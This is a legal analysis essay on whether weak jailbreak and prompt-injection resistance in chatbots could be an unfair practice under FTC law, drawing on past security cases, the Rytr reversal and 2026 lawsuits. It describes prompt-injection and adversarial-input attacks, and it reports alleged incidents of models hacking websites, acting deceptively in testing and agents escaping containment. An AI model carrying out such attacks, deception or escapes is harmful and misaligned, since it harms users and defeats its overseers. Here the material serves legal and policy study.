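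Suppose the scams cost their victims $5 million a year. The filter would cost $600,000 a year to run, and its over-refusals would cost legitimate users another $400,000 in wasted time. If the filter prevented half the losses, it would save $2.5 million at a cost of $1 million, and leaving it out would be hard to defend. But the scammers might move to another chatbot or to a free open-weight model. If enough moved that the filter prevented only a tenth of the losses, it would save $500,000, which is less than it cost. So even on these favourable facts, the FTC would need evidence about what the scammers would otherwise have done. Wyndham could not have made this argument, because its guests' card numbers were on its own network and hackers could not have got them from another hotel chain.

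### Failings in security cases and their jailbreak counterparts

Several failings that the FTC has repeatedly alleged in older cases have a fairly close counterpart at an AI company. All the examples in the middle column are allegations from cases that ended in settlements.

| Failing | Example from a security case | Jailbreak counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a known flaw unfixed | ASUS was slow to get router fixes to customers | A public jailbreak still works long after the company learned of it |
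| Not testing for misuse before release | Nomad did not properly check whether its code rejected invalid requests | Nobody at the company tries to jailbreak the model before release |
| Ignoring reports from outside | TRENDnet had no process for tracking reports of flaws | Researchers report jailbreaks and get no answer |
| Not watching for attacks | Nomad first heard of the theft from a social media user | The company does not look for accounts that use a known jailbreak again and again |

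The comparison in the first row is the weakest. ASUS could remove a flaw with new code, but a reworded version of a posted jailbreak may work the day after an AI company blocks the original. A regulator would have to ask how quickly and seriously the company responded, since the jailbreak's survival in some form is weak evidence of unreasonable security.

The other rows are more convincing because they concern how a company behaves, and it can do all these things without a perfect defence. It can read researchers' emails even if it can't fix everything they describe. It can also test a model against jailbreaks already on public forums before releasing it, which takes far less effort than searching for every possible jailbreak.

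Duties to test models against known jailbreaks and respond to jailbreak reports would also be easier to write into an order. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the LabMD order because a judge could not tell what a "reasonably designed" programme required. With these narrower duties, a judge could check whether a company had tested its model against a dated list of published jailbreaks, or whether it had responded to the reports it received.

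### What scholars have proposed

Well before chatbots became popular, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argued in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015) that the FTC should take the lead on regulating consumer robots, partly because it had an established body of law and had accommodated new technologies before.

Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), who worked in law and computer security, came closer to the question of jailbreaks in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* They wrote about people who fool a machine-learning model without breaking into the computer that runs it. Some of them had shown that the kind of image classifier a driverless car might use could mistake an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. They mainly examined whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the leading federal law against hacking, covers such tricks.

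In one hypothetical case from Calo and colleagues, a violent man buys a television advertisement in the area where he thinks his former partner now lives. He hides a sound in it that means nothing to a human listener but causes her voice assistant to post her location on social media. The man has caused serious harm, but he did it through the assistant's voice control, which exists to take spoken commands. Calo and colleagues thought the arguments for and against calling this hacking were about equally good. They also described a real case in which a man found that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court refused to treat him as a hacker because he had not bypassed any security protocol.

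They asked whether a machine's maker has any legal duty to make it hard to trick if tricking it is not hacking. They worried that companies would have too little reason to build robust systems if the FTC didn't treat this weakness as similar to poor security. In their view, a company that ignores the risk of tricking acts as irresponsibly, or as "unfairly", as one with any other kind of poor security.

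Calo and colleagues acknowledged a possible tension in wanting a narrow definition of hacking when prosecutors charge people but a broad definition of security when regulators judge companies. They suggested that the FTC could create a separate category of unfairness for products with inadequate resilience to known adversarial techniques, without having to decide that tricking an AI system is hacking. The word "known" limits the duty to attacks that a company could have learned about, such as a jailbreak already on a public forum.

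Their final recommendation was more tentative. They wanted incentives for more resilient systems, "perhaps" including FTC scrutiny of a company that released a cyber-physical system that was "too easy (whatever that comes to mean) to trick". In a cyber-physical system, software controls or senses physical things, such as a car, and most chatbots do not do this. They also wrote that no defence against doctored inputs had worked so far, so they could not have pointed to a better product on the market. Two of them discussed the essay on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal Podcast (2020) after the journal published it. The essay supports the general idea but does not deal with language models that refuse requests.

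One of their reasons for caution is now weaker. In 2018 they observed that the FTC's security cases always involved exposed personal information and were premised on traditional hacking, but the Nomad complaint of December 2025 involved neither.

Musser and colleagues considered the FTC's authority more directly in 2023. No case had yet claimed that selling a vulnerable AI system was itself unfair, but they found it "easy to imagine" that doing so could bring the kind of regulatory oversight that careless data security brings. They thought this especially likely where a weakness came from features that all machine-learning models share, since a company could reasonably anticipate it. A weakness shared by every model helps the FTC show foreseeability, but the company can also use it to argue that customers had nothing better to buy.

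They added that uncertainty over the FTC's power to treat poor security as unfair would carry over to AI. They made the modest recommendation that agencies explain how weaknesses in AI fit their existing powers and write concrete guidance on minimum security standards. Participants in the workshop behind the report did not favour comprehensive legislation on liability, because they thought legal understanding was still too immature. The report notes that individual authors don't necessarily endorse every recommendation. Neither this group nor Calo's argued that a company already breaks the law by selling an easily jailbroken chatbot.

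### What the FTC advised and asked in 2023

Part of the argument comes from a March 20, 2023 blog post by FTC staff about chatbots, deepfakes and cloned voices. The staff told companies to take reasonable precautions before putting such tools on the market. They wrote that warning customers against misuse was not enough and that deterrents should be durable and built in, so that outsiders could not easily undermine them. A safeguard that anyone can disable by pasting in a paragraph of text seems to fall short of that.

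The staff were writing mainly about tools that people use to deceive others. WilmerHale (2023) noted that they listed prompt injection, along with phishing emails and malware, among the things chatbots could help criminals produce. The staff did not describe prompt injection as a weakness for which the chatbot's seller might be liable.

In May 2023, FTC staff applied the unfairness test to generative AI, summarising it as a ban on practices that cause "more harm than good". Their main concern was chatbots that influence people's beliefs and behaviour. They also advised companies to consider foreseeable downstream uses when assessing risks, and to monitor how people actually used a tool after its release. This advice comes close to the duties in the table, but it is only advice.

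In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand. Mintz (2023) reported that investigators wanted to know whether the company had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices", or in unfair or deceptive practices relating to other risks to consumers, including reputational damage. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC asked about every actual or attempted prompt injection attack, and about OpenAI's policies for monitoring, preventing and mitigating them. It also asked about a bug that had let users see the titles of other people's chats and some payment information. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI had to explain how it evaluated a new model's safety before release.

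The FTC also asked OpenAI how many complaints it had received about the harms listed as "safety challenges" in the GPT-4 system card, a document in which the company had described the model's risks. A regulator could use a developer's own published list as strong evidence that a harm was foreseeable.

The demand apparently covered ordinary jailbreaks as well as hidden instructions from outsiders. In a letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), a senator complained that the FTC was making OpenAI "snitch" on users who had written prompts to get around ChatGPT's filters and rules. The senator called this a new form of surveillance that could chill free speech. To detect jailbreaks, a company has to look at what its customers write, including some who are curious, joking or doing research. This privacy problem is easy to overlook when AI models are compared with cameras and routers.

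The 2023 investigation of OpenAI shows that FTC lawyers thought resistance to malicious prompts was a proper subject for questions about data security, but not that they thought OpenAI's resistance was inadequate. The investigation does not appear to have led to a public complaint against the company.

### The attorneys general's letter of December 2025

State officials have more freedom than the FTC because their own statutes differ from Section 5. In December 2025, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), the coalition warned thirteen AI companies by letter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies. The attorneys general cited several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. They asked for robust safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings,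 and wanted the companies to commit to changes by January 16, 2026.

According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the attorneys general relied on state requirements that companies warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, protect children's privacy online, and refrain from "unfair, deceptive, or unconscionable" practices. They also wanted independent audits that regulators could read, and a right for outside researchers to evaluate models before release without retaliation. Companies would have to publish timelines for detecting and responding to problems.

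Several of these demands match rows of the table, but the letter was about "sycophantic" outputs, in which a model flatters or agrees with the user to win approval, and "delusional" ones. Such outputs typically cause harm in normal conversation, when the user hasn't tried to defeat any safeguard. An attorney general who believes that selling such a chatbot is unfair might well think the same about one with weak safeguards, but the letter doesn't cover that case. The letter also only made demands, so the companies broke no order by declining them.

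### The FTC investigation of 2026

The FTC's current investigation could produce much better evidence than a letter. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the October 14 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic were each more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and documents about privacy policies. If "safeguarding practices" includes internal test results and reports from researchers, the FTC may learn what each company knew about particular jailbreaks and when. It could then use the marketing materials to compare that knowledge with what the company told customers.

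The reporting ties the investigation more to AI agents breaking into outside systems than to jailbreaks. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, connected it with security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Curi described unreleased models that had hacked websites or acted deceptively or aggressively during testing. In such incidents, no user defeats the safeguards, and there may be no customer involved. The company itself is running the system that does the damage, so it cannot blame a jailbreaker. The FTC could therefore win a case over these incidents without settling anything about jailbreaks.

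The agency has said little about its legal theory and, according to CBS News, declined to comment beyond confirming the subpoenas. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has agreed with other officials that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. That view resembles the last step of the unfairness argument, though a general remark about safety falls well short of a charge that a particular release was unlawful.

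On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that people at other AI companies had also received demands and that the agency planned to send more to other organisations. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. This disclosure suggests that Anthropic thinks an order about design is possible, but it is not an admission that the models are unlawful, because companies have to disclose serious risks before selling shares.

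### The California lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, without waiting for the FTC, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets some private parties sue. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, helped lead the coalition behind the 2025 letter when he was New Jersey's attorney general.

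California has already used its Unfair Competition Law against weak security. In *People v. Illuminate Education, Inc*, the California Attorney General sued a company that held student records, alleging that an intruder had used administrator credentials to copy and delete data in a breach that affected 49 school districts and millions of students. The state also brought claims under more specific laws, including one that requires reasonable data security. Those laws made the case much easier to plead than one about jailbreaks would be.

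The nonprofits' theory is broader. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a legal wrong that harms the health or enjoyment of the public at large. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The groups say they were injured because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

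According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs object to five practices: trying to build AI that improves itself, trying to build AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. A jailbroken model that helps a user make a biological weapon might fall under catastrophic risk. But the allegations in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begin with the claim that hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked an outside platform.

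The plaintiffs also allege that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems", and they want a judge to stop further development. That allegation fits poorly with the unfairness argument about jailbreaks, in which a company acts wrongly by leaving out a defence it could have had at a reasonable price. If no adequate defence exists, the FTC can't compare the company with a more careful competitor. It has to show that selling the product at all does more harm than good, which is much harder for products with hundreds of millions of satisfied users.

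Meta declined to comment when the suit became public, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and no defendant had filed a response. Several states are separately suing OpenAI, largely over what it told people about ChatGPT's safety.

### An analogy is not a ruling

A judge could accept every row of the table and still dismiss an FTC case about jailbreaks. No court has held that a model's answering a forbidden request is a security failure, and the table relies on settlements. The similarity is also weakest on injury. In the older cases, people lost money or privacy through the attack itself. A jailbreak produces text, and whether anyone is harmed depends on what the jailbreaker does with it. Judge Donato dismissed the unfairness claim against D-Link because the FTC described flaws but identified no victims. A complaint that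 showed only that a model is easy to jailbreak would probably fail for the same reason.

The best reply is that Section 5 has always expanded by analogy, as Congress intended when it left the word "unfair" open-ended. The FTC has extended its unfairness power from hotel networks to the code of a token bridge without new legislation. This shows that the agency may bring a jailbreak case, but it is weaker evidence that the agency would win, since no judge has ruled on the theory in its broadest form.

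The result might depend on which court heard the case and what kind of harm it involved. The Eleventh Circuit thought an unfair practice must also violate an established legal standard, such as negligence. Negligence law readily protects people from physical injury, so a victim poisoned with a chatbot's help might fit that standard better than LabMD's patients did. The fraud victims in the invented example would fit less well. Under the economic loss rule, courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial harm, and Musser and colleagues list this rule among the reasons security cases so rarely produce a clear ruling on liability.

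It is also uncertain whether the commission would bring such a case. In December 2025 it published the Nomad complaint, but the same month it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

If the FTC wanted to establish the theory, it would do better to start with prompt injection. The woman whose assistant forwarded her bank statements is the company's own customer, and she did nothing to defeat the safeguards. A judge would need to accept only one new idea, that tricking a model can be a security failure just as breaking into a computer can. The FTC could then rely on that ruling in a case about a public jailbreak, although it would still have to address the fact that the user broke the rules on purpose.

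## The case that weak jailbreak resistance is not an unfair practice

Opponents of the unfairness argument point out that a chatbot can write a fake letter from a bank because it can write letters, and nearly everyone who asks it for letters has an honest reason. People have always committed fraud with general-purpose tools, and the law usually punishes the fraudster and not the toolmaker. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has an especially weak case for shifting blame to the company, since they deliberately got around its safeguards. Nobody knows how to make a model resist every jailbreak, so opponents fear that a duty to prevent misuse would effectively bar companies from selling chatbots.

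They also think Congress did not mean Section 5, which covers a company's own unfair practices, to make sellers responsible for everything their customers do. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, made much of this argument in a dispute over Rytr, a small company.

### An AI tool for writing reviews

In September 2024 the FTC, then under Lina Khan, accused Rytr of breaking Section 5. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate 43 kinds of text, such as emails, blog posts and story plots. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Rytr added a feature for testimonials and reviews in April 2021. A user chose a tone, such as "critical" or "convincing", typed a few keywords and received up to three drafts. Subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited drafts.

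The software made up details. When a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it produced a review written as if by a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked about a roof inspection and got a review written as if by a roofer who had used the company for over two years. The FTC said anyone who posted such drafts would almost certainly be publishing something false.

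According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches, and another generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The FTC charged Rytr with supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under this theory, a company can violate Section 5 by giving others the means to mislead the public, even if it never deals with the public itself. The FTC also charged Rytr with unfairness, alleging that the feature had "no or de minimis" (negligible) legitimate use and that fake reviews would mislead shoppers and take sales from honest businesses.

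Rytr settled, and the FTC's final order barred it for twenty years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" a generator of reviews. Under that wording, Rytr could still sell a general writing tool that would produce a review on request. So even the commissioners who brought the case objected to a dedicated feature and did not try to ban general-purpose chatbots. The consumer group Truth in Advertising (2024) supported the action, arguing that fake reviews, including AI-written ones, had made markets less efficient.

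### The two dissents

Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the Rytr settlement. Their dissents appear in *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024).

Melissa Holyoak dealt mainly with unfairness. The FTC had not identified any false review that someone had posted. It had assumed that users copied the drafts without reading them, but she thought a company that offered three versions probably expected people to compare them. She also thought the FTC had ignored obvious benefits. A drafting tool saves time, and even a wrong draft can be useful. Someone who read the made-up line about shedding might remember that their own dog had begun to shed more and warn other buyers. In her view, the FTC's unfairness power did not allow it to ban useful products just because people might misuse them.

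Holyoak also objected to settlements on grounds similar to Justin Hurwitz's. She thought the FTC was using them to advance theories that a court would probably reject.

Ferguson disputed the other charge, which he traced to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that sold clothing with false wool labels. The retailers knew the labels were false, but the company was still liable because it had given them the means to defraud shoppers. Later cases mostly involved either products that were deceptive in themselves or had no lawful purpose, such as punch boards for illegal lotteries, or misleading sales material that others repeated to consumers. Ferguson thought Rytr's tool belonged in neither group because it could help an honest customer write an honest review. He wrote that under the FTC's theory, the makers of pencils, printers, smartphones and billboards would be breaking the law too.

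Ferguson drew on copyright law. In *Sony* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable for illegal copying because the machine had substantial lawful uses. In *Grokster* (2005), it allowed liability for companies that distributed file-sharing software to promote infringement. Ferguson concluded that the seller of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses violates Section 5 only if the seller "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5. He added that he might have supported the complaint if the tool really had no legitimate use.

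### The reversal

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and try to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only commissioners, voted to cancel the Rytr order with Rytr's consent.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopted the dissents. The Commission wrote that it was "plainly wrong" to call a product inherently deceptive when it had a legitimate use that helped consumers. On unfairness, it found that the complaint had not adequately alleged that Rytr's platform "causes or is likely to cause any injury" and had offered no evidence that the harm outweighed the benefits. It wrote that consumers gain from new tools "even though almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses".

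This decision is the best FTC authority for a defendant in a jailbreak case. It carries more weight than a dissent or a speech because the commission formally issued it. But no court reviewed it, nobody involved had a reason to defend the old order, and a future commission could return to the earlier view.

The FTC's policy statements of 1980 and 1983 summarised settled law. The policy group TechFreedom argued in *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026) that the AI policy statement ordered by President Trump could not do the same, because there was so little law to summarise. In March 2026 the FTC's website listed only thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI, and none appeared to have produced a decision on the merits from a court, the commission or its administrative law judge. The shortage of rulings makes it hard for the FTC to claim that the law already forbids weak safeguards.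 It also means that companies can't point to a court decision that allows them.

### How far Rytr helps a company with weak safeguards

A defendant could argue that it has a stronger case than Rytr did. Rytr built and marketed a feature for writing reviews, and users did not have to trick it into making things up. The defendant has forbidden fraud and trained its chatbot to refuse requests for it. If selling Rytr's feature was not unfair, a company that tried to prevent misuse seems to have done less wrong. A rule that punished weak safeguards but not missing ones would also encourage companies to build none.

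The comparison helps the company less on benefits. The Rytr order banned a whole feature, including its honest uses, while an order to add a fraud filter would leave the chatbot on the market. The company could hardly defend fake bank messages as a legitimate use after training its own model to refuse them. It could still defend the honest requests that a filter would block by mistake, but that is a smaller benefit that engineers can measure. Hotel computer networks also have many lawful uses, but the FTC still objected to Wyndham's missing firewalls.

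Ferguson's pencils are also an imperfect comparison. A pencil maker doesn't know what its customers write, while a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers processes every request and can refuse some. The comparison works better for an open-weight model, because the developer no longer controls a copy that someone has downloaded.

Rytr helps a defendant most when nobody has been hurt. If the FTC's only evidence were researchers' demonstrations that a jailbreak works, the company could reply that in Rytr, even hundreds of thousands of questionable reviews were not enough without proof that anyone had posted one. That reply would fail in the previous section's invented example, where hundreds of people lost money, if the FTC could show that the chatbot wrote the messages that deceived them.

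### What the company knew

Knowledge matters under Ferguson's test, which he illustrated with *Waltham Watch*, a 1963 appeals court case. A clockmaker had licensed its famous trademark to another company, which used it to mislead buyers about who made its clocks. The court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about this and did nothing.

An AI company that has read about a public jailbreak knows that somebody will probably misuse its model. Ferguson's test seems to require more, because it depends on what the seller knew about the particular customer. Suppose the company's monitoring shows one account pasting in the jailbreak every day and producing hundreds of fake bank messages. If a bank then reports that its customers are receiving those messages and the company leaves the account open, the company looks much more like the clockmaker.

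The two commissioners set a demanding standard in Rytr, though. They accepted that "constructive knowledge", meaning what a company should have known, could be enough. But they did not think records of thousands of reviews met the standard, because the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone had published the reviews, let alone used them to deceive people. So the FTC would probably need something like the bank's report as well as the company's own logs.

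A strict knowledge test might reward companies for not looking. In March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, was unsympathetic to a similar excuse from Meta. Victims of an investment scam had sued the company over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Seeborg thought even a brief look at the ads would have raised suspicion. When Meta answered that software had reviewed them, he replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not rely on that choice to claim ignorance. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, criticised this as a superficial answer to the hard question of when a company "knows" something that only its machines have processed. The ruling concerned aiding and abetting fraud under state law, so it doesn't define knowledge under Section 5.

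The seller's knowledge might matter less if the FTC relied on unfairness alone. The statute's three tests do not mention knowledge, and the commissioners did not discuss it when they rejected the unfairness charge against Rytr. But Ferguson wrote in his dissent that the government must show the seller knew it was taking part in someone else's "unfair or deceptive act or practice", so he may want proof of knowledge whenever a customer directly causes the harm.

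The means-and-instrumentalities theory is also limited because it requires the customer to violate Section 5. The theory easily fits a case where a business uses a jailbroken chatbot to defraud consumers. But if a man uses one to poison a relative, his crime is probably not an unfair or deceptive act in commerce.

### The FTC's enforcement priorities

In his March *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, the FTC's consumer protection director, Christopher Mufarrige (2026), called promoting American AI a top priority and said that tackling deception helps new products win wide acceptance. His main examples, Air AI and Workado, were companies that had allegedly exaggerated what their own products could do. He presented the Rytr reversal as a correction of the previous leadership's mistakes. He argued that the law does not let the FTC condemn a technology merely because someone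 might misuse it.

Mufarrige was giving his own views, but he had said the same when the FTC announced the reversal, adding that the agency was targeting "fraud and tangible consumer harm". This should reassure an AI company if the complaint against it describes only what someone might do with a jailbreak.

It is less reassuring once there are victims. In the same speech, Mufarrige praised the FTC's actions against firms that help dishonest merchants take payments. One of them, Paddle, agreed in June 2025 to pay $5 million over allegations that it processed payments unfairly and facilitated tech-support scams. The FTC's current leadership is evidently willing to pursue a company whose service other people used for fraud. It also brought the unfairness charge against Nomad.

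Mufarrige also discussed an FTC study of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. The agency had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they evaluate and monitor harm to young users. The October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the FTC's interest in safeguards has grown since the speech. But the agency has not withdrawn its reasoning in Rytr, and a defendant would cite that reasoning against it.

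### Section 230

A company might also argue that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars the claim. This 1996 federal law prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, for example, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. The protection covers most civil claims and has no exception for the FTC.

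A chatbot is different because it writes the text itself. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, does not think the law protects a company from liability for its chatbot's output, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discussed why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

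A company accused over a jailbreak has a somewhat better Section 230 argument than most. The user demanded the forbidden text and worked to get it against the company's wishes, so the company could say that the user was the text's author. It would have to distinguish Seeborg's decision in *Bouck v. Meta*, where scammers had supplied the idea for their ads and Meta's AI tool had allegedly generated text and images to promote it. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers, but wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta". He therefore refused to dismiss the claims under Section 230.

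On the same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread scam ads. The scammers had written those ads, and Meta had only provided neutral tools for distributing them. A jailbroken chatbot that composes a fraudulent message seems closer to *Bouck*.

*Bouck* is also hard to reconcile with Rytr. Holyoak thought that any false statements in the reviews would belong to the users, who chose the tone and decided what to post, while Seeborg treated AI-generated words as the company's own. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter pointed out that Seeborg's approach could spare plaintiffs in false advertising cases from having to prove what a platform knew, which they must do to show that it contributed to someone else's false ad. They also noted that Seeborg was assuming the allegations were true, as judges do at that stage.

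In June 2026, however, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a federal law that bars certain state-law claims over false statements about securities. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped create the false ads, but that same argument brought their case within the securities law. A jailbreak case about fake bank messages would not normally fall under that law.

A defendant that loses on Section 230 may also face years of costly litigation before it can appeal. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta argued that it could appeal immediately when a trial judge rejected the defence. In August 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, disagreed and dismissed Meta's appeals for lack of jurisdiction, in an opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026).

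### The First Amendment

The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, as well as people's right to receive information. A court can't decide whether a safeguard is good enough without deciding which answers the model should have refused. Defendants can therefore argue that a rule about safeguards restricts what a chatbot may tell people. Ferguson raised a related concern in his Rytr dissent, warning that the FTC's theory would let it ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it to write a fake review.

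The leading decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that its chatbots had caused his death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. At that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that they were. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman (2025) stressed that this ruling applied only to that stage of the case, which left Conway room to change her mind.

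The free-speech group FIRE argued in a brief that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also called the ruling a mistake. These objections have some merit, since people read a chatbot's explanation of chemistry or politics for much the same reasons they read a book, and the Supreme Court has protected video games partly because they communicate ideas.

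But even if a chatbot's answers are speech, the First Amendment does not protect all speech. Governments may punish fraud, so requiring a safeguard against fake bank messages would raise fewer First Amendment difficulties than requiring one that blocks general information about poisons. A duty to prevent prompt injection would raise fewer still, because sending a user's bank statements to a thief is not protected speech.

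Conway also allowed product liability claims over the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over ideas or expressions in the conversations. She found that the company plausibly owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. The law firm Quinn Emanuel has observed that courts generally focus on design and foreseeable risk in cases about conversational AI. A plaintiff could describe weak safeguards as a design defect, though the company would answer that the harm came from what the chatbot wrote. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 in *Garcia*. One commentator told Fortune (2025) that this suggested some companies doubted the defence would work for chatbots. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

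The rulings of 2026 have added little on free speech. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused in July to dismiss a defamation suit over false statements that Google's AI allegedly made about an activist. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the judge put off the questions that no court had faced before. An April ruling in a suit that blames ChatGPT for its part in a murder and suicide was procedural. Judge Seeborg declined to pause the case because related state court proceedings would not resolve all of its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

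A pending case in Florida might produce a more useful answer, because the victim was not the chatbot's user. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband was killed. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI had asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The widow replied that the First Amendment did not protect the company from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026.

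## The case for suing over safety claims instead

Most of an AI company's defences concern what customers do with its chatbot or what the chatbot writes. These defences matter much less if the FTC objects to the company's own advertising. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers when any teenager can defeat its safeguards, the FTC could argue that the company misled parents about the product, without arguing that the safeguards are unreasonably weak.

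Even groups that want to keep the FTC away from chatbots' answers accept cases of this kind. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), those two groups and EFF, all campaigners for free expression, endorsed FTC cases against false claims about what AI products can do, including claims about an AI weapons detector and a chatbot that supposedly replaced a lawyer. They wrote that the agency keeps "ample authority" over AI companies' security claims and marketing, though not over the substance of what their systems say.

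### What the FTC would not have to prove

Suing over safety claims can be much easier, as Judge Donato's D-Link ruling shows. He let most of the FTC's deception claims proceed even though the agency had identified no victims. The agency would not need to identify victims in a jailbreak case either.

A suit over safety claims would not require proof that a competitor has a better filter. Even if nobody knows how to stop a particular jailbreak, a company has no excuse for advertising that the jailbreak doesn't work.

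The company's legal defences are also weaker. Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own advertisements, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading ones. The Rytr decision would do little to help the company, because nobody had accused Rytr of lying about its tool.

Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim when they make it. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), the lawyer Bilal Sayyed supported applying this rule to AI companies that make specific, testable claims. If a company advertises that its chatbot blocks nearly all jailbreaks but has never checked, the FTC can win without working out how many it actually blocks.

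In a suit over safety claims, a judge would still have to decide what the company promised by calling its model "safe." The FTC would also need tests showing how easily the safeguards fail.

### What a deception case cannot reach

A company can avoid most of this risk by promising very little. If it sells a chatbot without mentioning safety, the FTC would have to argue that the sale itself implied some protection, and that silence about weak safeguards misled people. That argument might work for a chatbot aimed at children, but it is harder to make for a general writing tool, because few people choose one based on whether it refuses to help fraudsters.

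The same problem affects outsiders. The retired teacher who lost her savings to a fake bank message never saw the chatbot's advertising, so nobody misled her about its safeguards. A deception claim fits better when the customer is also the person at risk, as with the teenager's parents or the woman whose AI assistant forwarded her bank statements.

A company can also leave a deception claim with little basis by showing every new user a plain notice that the chatbot's restrictions are easy to get around. The notice doesn't help the teacher, and the FTC could still argue that selling the chatbot was unfair.

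Winning a suit over a safety claim may not change the product. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF pointed out that the usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it. A company could delete "safe for teenagers" from its website and keep selling the same chatbot. Settlements sometimes require more than that. D-Link's, for example, required security tests and automatic updates. A court might be less willing to order such changes over an advertisement.

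### Which claims are specific enough to be false

Suppose a company advertises a chatbot to families as "built with safety in mind". Its system card, the technical report it publishes with the model, states that the model fulfilled 38 of 100 forbidden requests when testers used a jailbreak from a public forum.

The advertisement is probably too vague to sue over. It describes the company's intentions, and the company can show that it trained the model to refuse some requests and paid people to test it. Sayyed classifies "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, exaggeration that sellers are generally allowed to use. The system card's statement is far more specific, but it is true. So the company probably hasn't deceived anyone, even though a copied paragraph defeats its safeguards more than a third of the time.

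Small changes in wording can make a large difference. All the statements below are invented.

| Statement | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | Very little, unless the company ignored safety altogether |
| "We test every model for jailbreaks before release" | One release without the test |
| "Safe for teenagers" | Evidence that teenagers easily get harmful answers, once a court has decided what "safe" means |
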